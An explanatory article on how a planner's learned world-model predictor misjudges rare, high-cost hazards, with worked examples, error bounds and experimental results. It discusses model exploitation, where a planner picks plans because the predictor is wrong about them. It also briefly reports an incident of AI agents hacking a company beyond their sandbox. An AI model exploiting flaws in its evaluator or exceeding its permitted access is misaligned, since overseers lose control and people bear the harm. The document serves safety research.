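# Estimating a learned predictor's error on rare, high-cost outcomes in planning

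## How a planner uses a learned predictor and a fixed cost function

Some robots, vehicles and industrial controllers choose their actions by forecasting what several possible plans would lead to. They make these forecasts with a *predictor*, a model that has learned from data how the world responds to actions. Researchers also call it a world model or a dynamics model. A *cost function*, which is a rule that people write, gives each outcome a number that the system tries to keep low. The *planner* proposes plans, runs the predictor on each one, applies the cost function to the predicted outcomes and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

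A plan chosen this way is only as good as the forecasts. Most forecasting errors do little harm. For example, a car may end up ten centimetres from where the predictor put it, but the next forecast starts from the car's actual position. The serious errors concern *hazards*, rare outcomes with a very high cost, such as a collision. If the predictor gives a collision too low a probability, the planner will underestimate the expected cost of a dangerous plan. Because collisions are rare, the predictor's record on ordinary days will hardly show the mistake. Research in robotics, weather forecasting, reliability engineering and statistics offers ways to estimate this error and to plan despite it.

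### The planning loop

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is a prominent advocate of this design and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops such predictors. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Planning chains these predictions together. For a car, one pass goes like this:

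1. The system observes its surroundings and estimates the current state: its own position and speed, and those of everything nearby.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions (steer, brake, accelerate), each reaching a set number of steps ahead. That number is the *horizon*.
3. For each sequence, the predictor forecasts the state after the first action, then takes that forecast as the starting point for the second action, and so on to the horizon.
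4. The cost function gives every forecast state a number, and the planner adds the numbers up.
5. The system carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence, throws the rest away and goes back to step 1.

In symbols, with *c* for the cost function, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the states ahead, and *H* for the horizon, the *predicted cost* of a plan is

Ĵ(plan) = Ê[ *c*(*s*₁) + *c*(*s*₂) + … + *c*(*s*_H) ]

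where Ê is an average over the futures that the predictor considers possible, each weighted by the probability the predictor gives it. The *true cost* J(plan) is the same sum averaged over what would happen in the world. The planner can minimise only the first. The people in the car care about the second. When the true cost is the higher of the two, the gap is the plan's *optimism*.

Control engineers call this loop *model predictive control*, which LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zürich, traced to the 1960s. Because the planner discards everything but the first action and then plans again, it can correct for errors in its predictions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a quadrotor drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second and whose lower-level flight controller runs around 200 times a second. If a gust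 pushes the drone off its forecast path, a new plan from the new position arrives within about a tenth of a second. But replanning can't help when an outcome is over before the next observation, such as when the drone flies into a cable that the predictor left out.

Step 2 doesn't specify how the planner generates proposals. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides LeCun showed at Harvard (LeCun, 2024), lists gradient-based methods, graph search, dynamic programming and tree search. A common choice with learned predictors is the *cross-entropy method*. The planner draws, say, 1,000 action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, has the predictor forecast the outcome of each, and keeps the 100 with the lowest predicted cost. It shifts and narrows the distribution to fit those 100, draws another 1,000 from it, and repeats. After ten rounds, the distribution covers a small range of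 similar plans, and the planner takes their average. Choosing a single action this way takes 10,000 forecasts. The method also keeps plans that have a low predicted cost only because the predictor is wrong about them, which researchers call *model exploitation*.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety literature, distinguishes planning from training a policy on experience simulated by the predictor, where the system may no longer use the predictor when it acts but can still carry its biases. A planner uses the predictor for every decision, so the predictor's error on the plan being considered matters directly.

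### Costs that people fix in advance

LeCun originally proposed his version of this design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Only part of the cost in it is strictly fixed. The cost module measures the system's "discomfort" as a single number and has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. People specify the intrinsic cost, and training doesn't change it. The critic learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead than the planner looks.

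By 2024 LeCun was calling the approach "objective-driven AI" and had divided the costs by purpose. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. In the Zürich talk, it is zero when the system has done the task and positive otherwise. The Harvard slides define guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies these to every state along the predicted path, so a plan that reaches the goal but runs someone over on the way should score badly. AMI Labs describes its aim in nearly the same terms, as planning action sequences to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

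Setting the cost externally means that people choose the rule and that neither the predictor's training nor the planner's search can alter it. Many systems work differently. In the general formulation that Wang and colleagues give, the learned model also predicts the safety cost, and they cite MuZero, a planning system from DeepMind, as one that learns its own internal reward. An error in such a system may be in the learned cost as easily as in the forecast. LeCun's division rules out errors in a learned cost, at least for the guardrails, but the rule still has to be applied to a forecast because nothing else is available during planning.

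In the slides, the system finds the action sequence that "minimizes the objectives", task and guardrails together. When a guardrail is one term in that sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a small enough predicted risk. This is reasonable, since a car could never leave the garage if any risk ruled out a plan. But it means that the guardrail's effect depends on the probability the predictor assigns to the harm.

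### What safety by design requires of the predictor

LeCun calls a planner with guardrail costs "intrinsically safe" and says that nobody can jailbreak it, because every output has to come from the minimisation: "It can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective." He argued in Zürich that a large language model, by contrast, becomes safe only through fine-tuning, meaning further training to adjust its behaviour, and that there is always some way to break that conditioning.

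Much of this seems right. A user's prompt cannot rewrite a cost term that sits outside the trained network, and engineers can read the term, argue about it and test it separately. (The claim about jailbreaks is too broad, since Wang and colleagues catalogue attacks that tamper with a system's observations or training data without changing its objectives.) But the planner minimises the guardrail cost of *forecast* states. Inferring safe behaviour from this requires a further assumption that, for the plan the planner chooses, the predictor gives roughly the right probability to every outcome the guardrails penalise.

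A predictor with good average accuracy may still be wrong about the rare, high-cost outcomes of the plan the planner chooses. A hazard that occurs once in a thousand runs contributes almost nothing to the average error, and the chosen plan may differ from the situations used to compute that average. The problem is worse when the training data contain few or no accidents.

LeCun's own work allows for uncertain predictions. The Harvard slides include a version in which the predictor generates a set of plausible futures, and the planner can optimise for the average or the worst of them. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable a prediction is. When an action's outcome is uncertain, he suggests taking the action, observing the result and correcting the model. He was talking about curiosity,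 with infants throwing toys off a highchair as the example, and the suggestion does not apply to collisions. The slides likewise reserve reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, for when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, so the system would adjust its world model or critic for a hazard only after an accident.

A second difficulty is that a predictor that works with abstractions may leave out rare hazards. AMI Labs builds predictors that forecast an abstract representation of the world and ignore details that nobody could predict. In Zürich, LeCun gave the example of a camera panning across a lecture hall, where no model could know in advance which chairs will be empty and a model that tries to predict this will learn badly. But a rare hazard is also hard to predict, and the principle of ignoring unpredictable details includes no exception for hazards. Wang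 and colleagues make the general point that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the system needs to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun was still publicly confident about AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports him calling that year's incidents with AI agents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, "totally preventable" and blaming leaky, badly designed sandboxes. In Seoul on 12 October, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him at the same event as saying that, given proper safety standards, developing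 AI is safer than building jets. These remarks concern containment and standards and do not address the premise about the predictor. The jet comparison is still useful, because aircraft engineers earn confidence partly by quantifying rare failures, and a guardrail cost needs its predictor's rare failures quantified in the same way.

### Three faults that make a bad plan look cheap

Suppose a car hits a cyclist while following a plan with a low predicted cost. This could happen in three ways. The predictor may have forecast the collision correctly, but the cost function assigned it no cost because its designers included collisions with vehicles and pedestrians and forgot cyclists. Or the cost function may have included cyclists but failed to identify this one in a correct forecast. It identifies cyclists by certain features of the predicted state, and someone bent low over a loaded cargo bike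 did not match them. Finally, the predictor may have forecast an empty lane, in which case the cost function was complete and worked as written, but the forecast was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also treat prediction and evaluation as separate stages, to distinguish incorrect predicted futures from unsafe selection. In their example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal state no longer records where the obstacle is, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. The error begins in the robot's memory, before the predictor has forecast anything, but it affects planning in the same way as a wrong prediction of the obstacle's motion. In both cases, the cost function assigns a low cost to a future that will not occur.

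After an accident, engineers can often tell whether the forecast or the cost function was at fault by running the cost function on what actually happened. A high cost suggests that the forecast was wrong. If the cost is low, the fault is probably in the cost function, and engineers can read through its terms to see whether the harm is missing or misread. This test is less reliable for a system that plans in an abstract representation. If the network that encodes sensor data leaves out a cyclist, it will also leave the cyclist out when it encodes the true outcome, and engineers will wrongly rule out the learned part of the system. For such a system, they should check whether the predicted state contains the information. If it does and the cost function overlooks it, the cost function has misread the state. Otherwise, the forecast is wrong.

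Changing the cost function can fix an omission or a misreading, but it can't reliably fix a wrong forecast.

### A fast plan and a slow plan

A planner can choose either of two plans for driving a car to the same destination. The fast plan has an ordinary cost of 0 and the slow plan has an ordinary cost of 10. Either may end in a collision, which costs 100,000. A plan's *hazard probability* is the chance that carrying it out once leads to a collision. The true hazard probability is 1 in 1,000 for the fast plan and 1 in 100,000 for the slow one, but the predictor estimates it as 1 in 100,000 for both.

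| Plan | Ordinary cost | True hazard probability | True cost | Predicted hazard probability | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Slow | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The planner picks the fast plan because its predicted cost is 1, compared with 11 for the slow plan. The fast plan's true expected cost is 100, so the choice loses 89 on average. The predictor is right about the slow plan, and it underestimates the fast plan's collision probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This error is also unlikely to show up quickly in experience. The fast plan does cost 10 less in 999 runs out of 1,000, and a fleet that tried it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no collision.

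Making the guardrail stricter does not change the planner's choice. If the cost of a collision rises tenfold, to 1,000,000, the predicted costs become 10 for the fast plan and 20 for the slow plan. The difference is 10 whatever the collision cost, because the predictor gives both plans the same hazard probability and the collision term cancels out. The true loss from choosing the fast plan, however, grows from 89 to 980. A hard limit that rejects any plan with a predicted hazard probability above 1 in 10,000 would allow both plans. Worst-case planning, one of the options on LeCun's slides, also picks the fast plan, because the total cost with a collision is 100,000 on the fast plan and 100,010 on the slow plan.

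A more accurate hazard probability would help, even if it were still well off. The fast plan is the better choice only if its collision risk adds less than 11 to its cost, which means a hazard probability below 1.1 in 10,000. The true probability is about nine times that. If the predictor estimated 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the true probability, the collision risk would add 20 to the fast plan's cost, and the planner would choose the slow plan.

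## How errors in prediction become errors in predicted cost

The fast plan's optimism of 99 came from one wrong probability. Because the planner chains its forecasts, a mistake early in a plan can also affect the cost of every later step. The total error is easiest to work out for a single fixed plan, without the separate problem that searching over many plans adds. The results also hold for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every state, and researchers usually state them for policies.

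### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it while working out how many steps a system needs to learn good behaviour in an unfamiliar environment. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and *c*_max. Suppose also that the *transition error* is at most ε, meaning that the predictor and the world never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event at the next step. The cost function is fixed and exact. Then over *H* steps, counting the present one, whose cost is already known,

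|J − Ĵ| ≤ *c*_max × ε × *H*(*H* − 1)/2

The *H*² factor arises because errors can persist. A mistake at the first step can leave a share ε of the probability in the wrong state for the remaining *H* − 1 steps. At worst, the actual cost of each of those steps is *c*_max and the predicted cost is zero. A mistake at the second step can do the same for *H* − 2 steps, and so on down to one, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. The bound includes *c*_max because it must cover the case where all the misplaced probability belongs on the worst outcome. If a collision costs 100,000 and everything else costs about 10, the collision accounts for nearly the whole bound, however rare it is.

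Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this sum overcounts. It treats every step as misplacing a fresh ε of the probability, so over a long horizon the misplaced share can come to more than the whole. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability that the predictor and the world still put on the same states. At least 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so after *t* steps no more than 1 − (1 − ε)^*t* can be in the wrong place. Adding this up over the horizon gives

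|J − Ĵ| ≤ *c*_max × [*H* − (1 − (1 − ε)^*H*)/ε]

With 100 steps and a transition error of 5%, the older formula bounds the gap at 248 times *c*_max, although the total cost can't exceed 100 times *c*_max. The newer formula bounds the gap at 80 times *c*_max.

This improvement does little for rare hazards. At a transition error of 1 in 100,000, the two formulas differ by less than a tenth of a percent over 100 steps, because the old one is the best straight-line approximation to the new one when errors are small. No one can tighten the new bound without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example that, rewritten in terms of cost, describes a missed hazard. A car starts in a safe state that costs nothing. At every step it has a probability ε of slipping into a second state, where it stays and each step costs *c*_max. The predictor gives this slip a probability of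 zero. The gap between true and predicted cost then equals the bound.

Many systems also discount future costs, multiplying the cost *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is a little below 1. Kearns and Singh call 1/(1 − γ) the horizon time, because costs much further ahead than that add little to the total. The horizon time replaces *H* in the lemma. The original discounted bound contains the square of the horizon time, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 110 times as large.

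### An exact expression for the gap

For a fixed policy, the gap can also be written exactly. Jamieson states the simulation lemma as an identity in course slides on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington. At each state the policy visits in the model, the identity compares the real and predicted probabilities of each next state and weights the difference by that next state's real value.

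Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, derive a mirror image of this that is easier to measure. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of simulated agents on episodes that a world model generates, under a limit on cost. The model also learns to predict cost, using a small network called the cost head. Take one policy and run it for *H* steps from the same starting states, once in the real environment and once in the model. The difference in cost is

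J − Ĵ = Σ γ^*t* [ B_c(*t*) + γ B_V(*t*) ], summed over *t* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1

B_c, the cost head's bias, is the average real cost of a step minus the average predicted cost. B_V, the bias in predicting future cost, is the model's own estimate of the cost still to come, averaged over the next states that really follow, minus the same estimate averaged over the next states that the model forecasts. Both biases are averages over the states that the real system visits.

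The proof considers the total cost when the real system runs for the first *t* steps and the model estimates the cost of the rest. This total is the predicted cost Ĵ when *t* = 0 and the real cost J when *t* = *H*. Increasing *t* by one changes the total by exactly the error made at that step, so these errors add up to J − Ĵ.

When people specify the cost function and it reads the state correctly, B_c is zero and B_V is the whole gap. On the fast plan, the real and forecast probabilities of moving into a collision differ by 0.00099. Multiplying this difference by the collision cost of 100,000 gives the plan's optimism, 99. Errors can also cancel, so a predictor that overstates one hazard and understates another may get a plan's total cost right by luck.

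Shmueli and Shperberg turn the expression into a safety margin. Suppose the average cost bias is at most ε_c, and the average transition error at most ε_P, at every step. With their settings, a discount of 0.99 and 14 steps, the gap can't exceed

13.1 × ε_c + 83.2 × *c*_max × ε_P

so a policy whose predicted cost is at least this far below a limit also meets the limit in reality. This improves on the lemma in one respect, because ε_P is an average over states that the system visits rather than a worst case over all states.

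When the largest cost is high, the transition error must still be very small for the margin to be useful. With a collision cost of 100,000, an exact cost function and a transition error of only 1 in 100,000, the margin on each plan's predicted cost is 83. The slow plan costs 10 more than the fast one in ordinary driving, so this margin is far too wide to tell them apart. Reducing it below 10 would require a transition error of about 1 in 830,000.

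Part of this margin is slack, because the formula allows for a collision cost at every remaining step. If a collision ends the run and counts once, the same argument gives a margin of about 12, which is still more than 10. The harder problem is that using the margin requires knowing ε_P. To show that ε_P is below 1 in 100,000, one would have to show that the predictor's probability for every hazard is accurate to that level, which would make the margin largely unnecessary.

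### How large the gap was in one system

CA-MAMBA does well by the usual measures. Its tests include simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, where the cost is the number of units the team loses, and simulated robots that incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. After 100,000 steps in the game itself, it had a lower cost than two methods without a world model on 23 of 24 combinations of a battle and a casualty limit, and a higher win rate on 22. No method met a limit of zero casualties within those 100,000 steps.

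Shmueli and Shperberg had detailed enough records to compare predicted and real cost on 18 training runs. Three were on a battle of eight soldiers against eight, and 15 were on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot whose joints are split between two agents. The model predicted too little cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and the real cost in the other run was almost zero. In the battle, the shortfall was 33% of the real cost. On HalfCheetah with the standard cost weight, it was 35%, but the three runs behind that average varied widely, with shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%. The comparison spreads each episode's real cost evenly over its length, so it could hide a larger gap during a short burst of losses.

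An unbiased predictor would rarely underestimate cost 17 times in 18, even allowing for the tasks and methods the runs share. The policies were trained inside the same model to minimise predicted cost, which may have contributed to the underestimates.

In the battle, the cost head contributed very little of the error. Its bias was under 1% of the real cost, while the forecasts of the next state understated the cost still to come by 7 to 8% in all three runs. Replacing the learned cost with a fixed rule, as LeCun proposes, would have removed very little of the gap. In HalfCheetah, the two measured biases add up to only about a tenth of the average shortfall, and the rest has not been explained yet.

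The safety margin could not have given a useful warning, because it exceeds any possible gap once the transition error passes 0.16. On HalfCheetah, the best available estimate of that error was an upper limit of 0.73 for each agent. Some of the 0.73 is not error, because the method compares a forecast with an estimate made after the next observation, and these differ even for a perfect model. The records do not show how much of it comes from this difference.

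### Setting the cost weight from real outcomes

If predicted cost is too low, one remedy is to give cost more weight. CA-MAMBA's training objective is reward minus a weight β times cost, with both on a common scale. After each real episode, the system raises β if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. SafeDreamer, an earlier single-agent system, adjusts its weight using the cost in imagined episodes when it trains a policy with such an objective. By the exact expression, a weight set this way holds imagined cost to the limit, so real cost misses the limit by the model's bias. When the weight is adjusted using measured cost, the real average meets the limit if the weight settles.

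Shmueli and Shperberg tried several rules on the eight-against-eight battle with a limit of zero casualties, three runs each:

| How the cost weight is set | Weight at the end | Units lost per battle | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at one | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at five | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

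Using imagined cost to set the weight led to a lower weight and more casualties, as the theory predicts, but the difference in casualties is about as large as the variation between runs. The HalfCheetah results are mixed. With a limit of 25, the average cost ended at 87 when the weight was set from imagined cost and at 17 when it was set from measured cost. With a limit of 5, both averages were too high, but two of three runs met the limit with imagined cost and one of three with measured cost. In the combat task, a fixed weight of one works well, so the model's cost estimates contain useful information. With a fixed weight of five, the agents learn to avoid combat and lose every battle. The rules also count survivors as losses when enemies remain, so these agents are scored as losing all eight units.

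All of this depends on cost being common. The team loses about two units in a typical battle, so every episode provides a measured cost that can be used to adjust the weight. If the cost came instead from a collision with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the measured cost would be zero for hundreds of episodes, and nothing would raise the weight until the first crash.

Raising the weight on predicted cost after a crash may not prevent another one, however high the weight goes. Shmueli and Shperberg show this with a one-step problem. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, and the limit on cost is zero. The training data never contained the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The predicted score is reward minus β times predicted cost, so for any weight β it is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the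 unsafe one. The system picks the unsafe action, measures a cost of 1, raises β, and repeats this forever. The weight can only multiply a difference in predicted cost, and here that difference is zero. Multiplying the collision's cost by ten did not help with the fast and slow plans for the same reason.

We don't know how close CA-MAMBA came to this failure. Its cost head was accurate on average, but Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often it predicts a cost on the steps where a unit dies.

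### Why average accuracy hides the error

A common score for probability forecasts is *log loss*. For each case, take the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, take its natural logarithm and change the sign, then average over all cases. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. On the fast plan, a predictor that says 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 has a higher expected log loss than a perfect one by

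0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999) ≈ 0.0046 − 0.0010 = 0.0036 nats

A predictor that gives a 50% chance to something that happens a little over 54% of the time incurs the same log loss penalty. In a car, that might be whether the vehicle ahead will change lanes, and being wrong by four percentage points would rarely matter. The fast-plan error, however, understates the expected cost by 99 per run. Mean squared error is even less sensitive to it. The perfect predictor scores about 0.001, and the wrong one scores only about 0.000001 more, a rise of one part in a thousand. These figures are for the fast plan alone. If that plan makes up 1% of the test cases, the error raises the overall log loss by 0.000036 nats.

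The second term in the sum is negative, so the wrong predictor scores slightly better whenever there is no collision. A test of 1,000 runs of the fast plan has a 37% chance of containing no collisions. In that case, the predictor that understates the risk a hundredfold scores better than the perfect one, and an engineer who picks predictors by test score would choose the wrong one.

### Errors that change the decision

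Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested whether a predictor's total error indicates how well a planner will perform with it. In their small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour that stays the same throughout each episode. They ran the same planner with 55 predictors. They made 48 of these by combining the world's true rules with random noise, choosing how much noise to add to the numbers that matter and how much to the distractions. The other seven were neural networks trained on data.

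Total error was only weakly correlated with success. The rank correlation was −0.25, where −1 would mean that predictors with higher error always had lower success. The researchers then calculated what they call *decision-relevant prediction error*, the average squared error over ten forecast steps on only the numbers that matter. Its correlation with success was −0.84. Two of the noisy predictors had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the one whose errors fell on the distractions and 37% of the time with the one whose errors fell mostly on the numbers that matter.

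Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a colour that used to be a distraction marks which of two squares is the goal, and the other square is a hazard that ends the episode. Noise in the predictor on that colour was harmless in the first version. In the second, the agent's success rate fell from 97% to 82%, and it walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes.

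One learned predictor trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key, and it never learned what picking up the key does. At the moment of pickup it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", where anything under 0.5 means no. The door therefore never opened in its forecasts, and the planner never reached the goal in any episode. Yet its total error matched that of predictors with which the planner succeeded 97% of the time. Even its average error on the carrying variable, 0.070, was lower than the 0.080 of a network that trained on more balanced data and usually led to success, because random behaviour so seldom reaches the key.

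Here the predictor missed an event the agent needed, so the planner overestimated the cost and the agent wandered behind the wall. If a predictor missed a collision in the same way, the planner would underestimate the cost.

Decision-relevant error would not have solved the problem either, because it is also an average and hardly changes with events that are rare in the test data. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven learned predictors by success, and the network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. The strong correlation comes from the 48 artificial predictors, and partly from the set-up, since the planner reads only the six numbers that matter and noise elsewhere could not have hurt its performance. The researchers also knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the world. When they tried to estimate which ones mattered from data, about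 40% of the weight went to distractions, and the measure did no better than total error. Their advice to check error separately on critical events seems the most useful part for hazards, though it requires knowing which events are critical.

A predictor's error can also change the predicted costs of plans without changing which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the predictor understated the collision probability of both the fast and slow plans by 0.00099. Both predicted costs would be 99 too low, but the planner would still rank the plans correctly, because only errors that differ between plans can change their ranking.

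Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split prediction error into a part shared by all action sequences and a part specific to each. They study predictors that forecast an abstract representation, the type that AMI Labs builds. They start a simulator from one exact state, run 300 different action sequences and compare each outcome with its forecast. The shared part is the average error over all 300 sequences, and the sequence-specific part is the error that remains for each. Across four predictors and four tasks, the shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations. The researchers then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time, which a real planner could not do. In six of the 14, correcting only the smaller, sequence-specific part gave a better ranking of the sequences and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, even though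 it left more total error.

This does not always hold. The planner scores each forecast by its squared distance from a goal, so the same shift in every forecast can move one closer to the goal and another further away. In a separate test with a different predictor, correcting the shared part of the error worked better on two tasks. On a task that involves moving a cube, even ranking sequences by their encoded true outcomes was useless, so the fault lay in the representation or the planner's distance measure. The tasks contain no rare hazards, and all 300 sequences came from one predictor's own planner.

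In the same study, one predictor was trained with a term that keeps its representations of different situations apart. Without that term, the representations became nearly identical, which made them very easy to predict. Prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but the planner did worse on every task. Training for the kind of accuracy that helps planning has also proved difficult. Min and colleagues ran 72 training runs with six objectives, several of them aimed at the differences between actions. Some did improve those forecasts, but none of the new objectives brought a confirmed gain over ordinary training in tests with a working planner.

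## Why choosing the cheapest predicted plan favours mistaken predictions

The simulation lemma limits the error in the predicted cost of one plan. But a planner predicts the costs of many plans and chooses the plan with the lowest prediction. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and the lowest is more likely to be one of those that are too low. So a predictor can be unbiased over all plans and still underestimate the cost of the chosen plan.

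### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true cost of 100. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each prediction is right on average, but the lowest of the 1,000 averages about 68, so the planner underestimates the cost of its chosen plan by about 32 on average. With three plans, the lowest prediction would average about 92, and with 10,000 plans about 61, so the underestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

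Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, in which analysts rank options by estimated value, and suggested that the curse may be one reason decision makers distrust the results.

The curse doesn't depend on normal errors. The lowest prediction can never be higher than the prediction for any particular plan, including the plan that is truly cheapest. If every prediction is right on average, then

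average of the lowest prediction ≤ lowest true cost ≤ true cost of the chosen plan

and the gap between the two ends is the optimism of the chosen plan, averaged over many choices.

In the example, the chosen plan costs more than predicted, but no other plan would have cost less, because they all have the same true cost. The planner can choose a worse plan if the predictor is less accurate about some plans than others. Say 500 plans are familiar, with a true cost of 100 and errors of standard deviation 10. The other 500 are unfamiliar, with a true cost of 110 and errors of standard deviation 20. The planner will pick an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time. The predicted cost of that plan will average about 49, but its true cost will be 110.

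The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the planner will usually choose a clearly superior plan despite errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler's original simulation of this contained a mistake, but their 2007 correction confirms that disappointment shrinks as the differences in true value grow. They recommend using Bayesian methods to move each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. To do this, an engineer has to know roughly how noisy the predictor is for each kind of plan.

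### A missed hazard among many plans

Assuming normally distributed errors understates the problem for hazards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans lead to a collision and the rest are safe. The hazardous plans cut a corner, so apart from the collision they have a slightly lower cost than any safe plan. The predictor has an independent 5% chance of missing each collision and never predicts one for a safe plan.

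The planner discards the plans with a predicted collision, because the cost function makes them very expensive, and takes the cheapest of the rest. If the predictor has missed even one of the ten collisions, that plan wins. The probability of this is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

By ordinary standards this is an excellent predictor. It is wrong about one plan in 2,000 on average, an error rate of 0.05%. How much harm the error does depends on how the system uses the forecasts:

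| How the system picks a plan | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1% |
| At random from those with no predicted collision | 0.05% |
| The cheapest with no predicted collision | 40% |

Using the predictor as a filter makes the system 20 times safer than picking plans at random. Taking the cheapest plan that passes the filter then makes it 800 times more dangerous, so picking at random, without the predictor or the cost function, would have been safer.

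A larger search makes the planner more likely to pick a hazardous plan. With 10,000 plans, 100 of them hazardous, and a 5% chance of missing each hazard, the chance of picking a hazardous plan is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. A search of this size is realistic, since the cross-entropy planner described earlier makes 10,000 forecasts to choose one action. For the chance to fall to 1%, the predictor could miss only about one hazard in 10,000.

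This argument assumes that hazardous plans have lower ordinary costs than safe ones. If their ordinary costs were no different, the planner would pick a hazardous plan about 0.05% of the time. But hazardous plans often do have lower ordinary costs. For example, a driver saves time by going faster, leaving smaller gaps and not waiting for a clear view, and a cost function that rewards progress will assign those plans a lower ordinary cost.

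Independent misses are also a strong assumption. Suppose the ten hazards have a common cause, such as a glass barrier that the predictor either recognises or doesn't, so that the predictor misses all of them in 5% of situations and none in the rest. The planner then picks a hazardous plan 5% of the time, whether it chooses among 1,000 plans or 10,000. If the hazards fall into two groups of five with separate causes, the figure is just under 10%. The risk depends on how many separate chances the predictor has to be wrong, which may be far fewer than the number of plans.

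Shared misses are less frequent, but they are harder to recover from. When misses are independent from one moment to the next, replanning before reaching the barrier will probably reveal the collision. But a predictor that doesn't recognise the barrier will miss the collision every time the planner replans. Adding a second predictor will not help either if it learned from the same data and also doesn't recognise the barrier.

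### Model exploitation

Picking a plan because the predictor missed its hazard is a form of model exploitation. Control engineers were writing about exploiting uncertain models in the 1990s, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026). The term "model exploitation" became standard after a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues.

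Others have called it "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They trained a predictor on 40,000 episodes, then used it to train policy networks with between 1 and 2,000 units in the hidden layer. Larger networks kept scoring better inside the predictor, but in the actual game performance got worse beyond about 250 units. A larger network can represent more policies, including better ones, but also more policies about which the predictor is badly wrong.

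Some mistaken predictions are easy to spot. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze that reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven because its predictor lets it pass through a wall. The paper suggests showing people pairs of imagined sequences, concentrating on places where the predictor is uncertain, and asking which is more realistic. With 1,600 such comparisons, the share of moves predicted correctly in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, although the answers came from a program that knew the true maze. The approach suits visible violations of physics, such as a car driving through a barrier. But a person watching a few imagined drives could not tell that the predictor was producing collisions in 1 drive in 100,000 when the true rate was 1 in 1,000.

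*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the idea a precise definition. A predictor is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J(A) < J(B) and Ĵ(B) < Ĵ(A)

In other words, A has the lower true cost, but the predictor assigns the lower cost to B. The definition requires only that the predictor put at least one pair in the wrong order, regardless of how often a planner would pick B.

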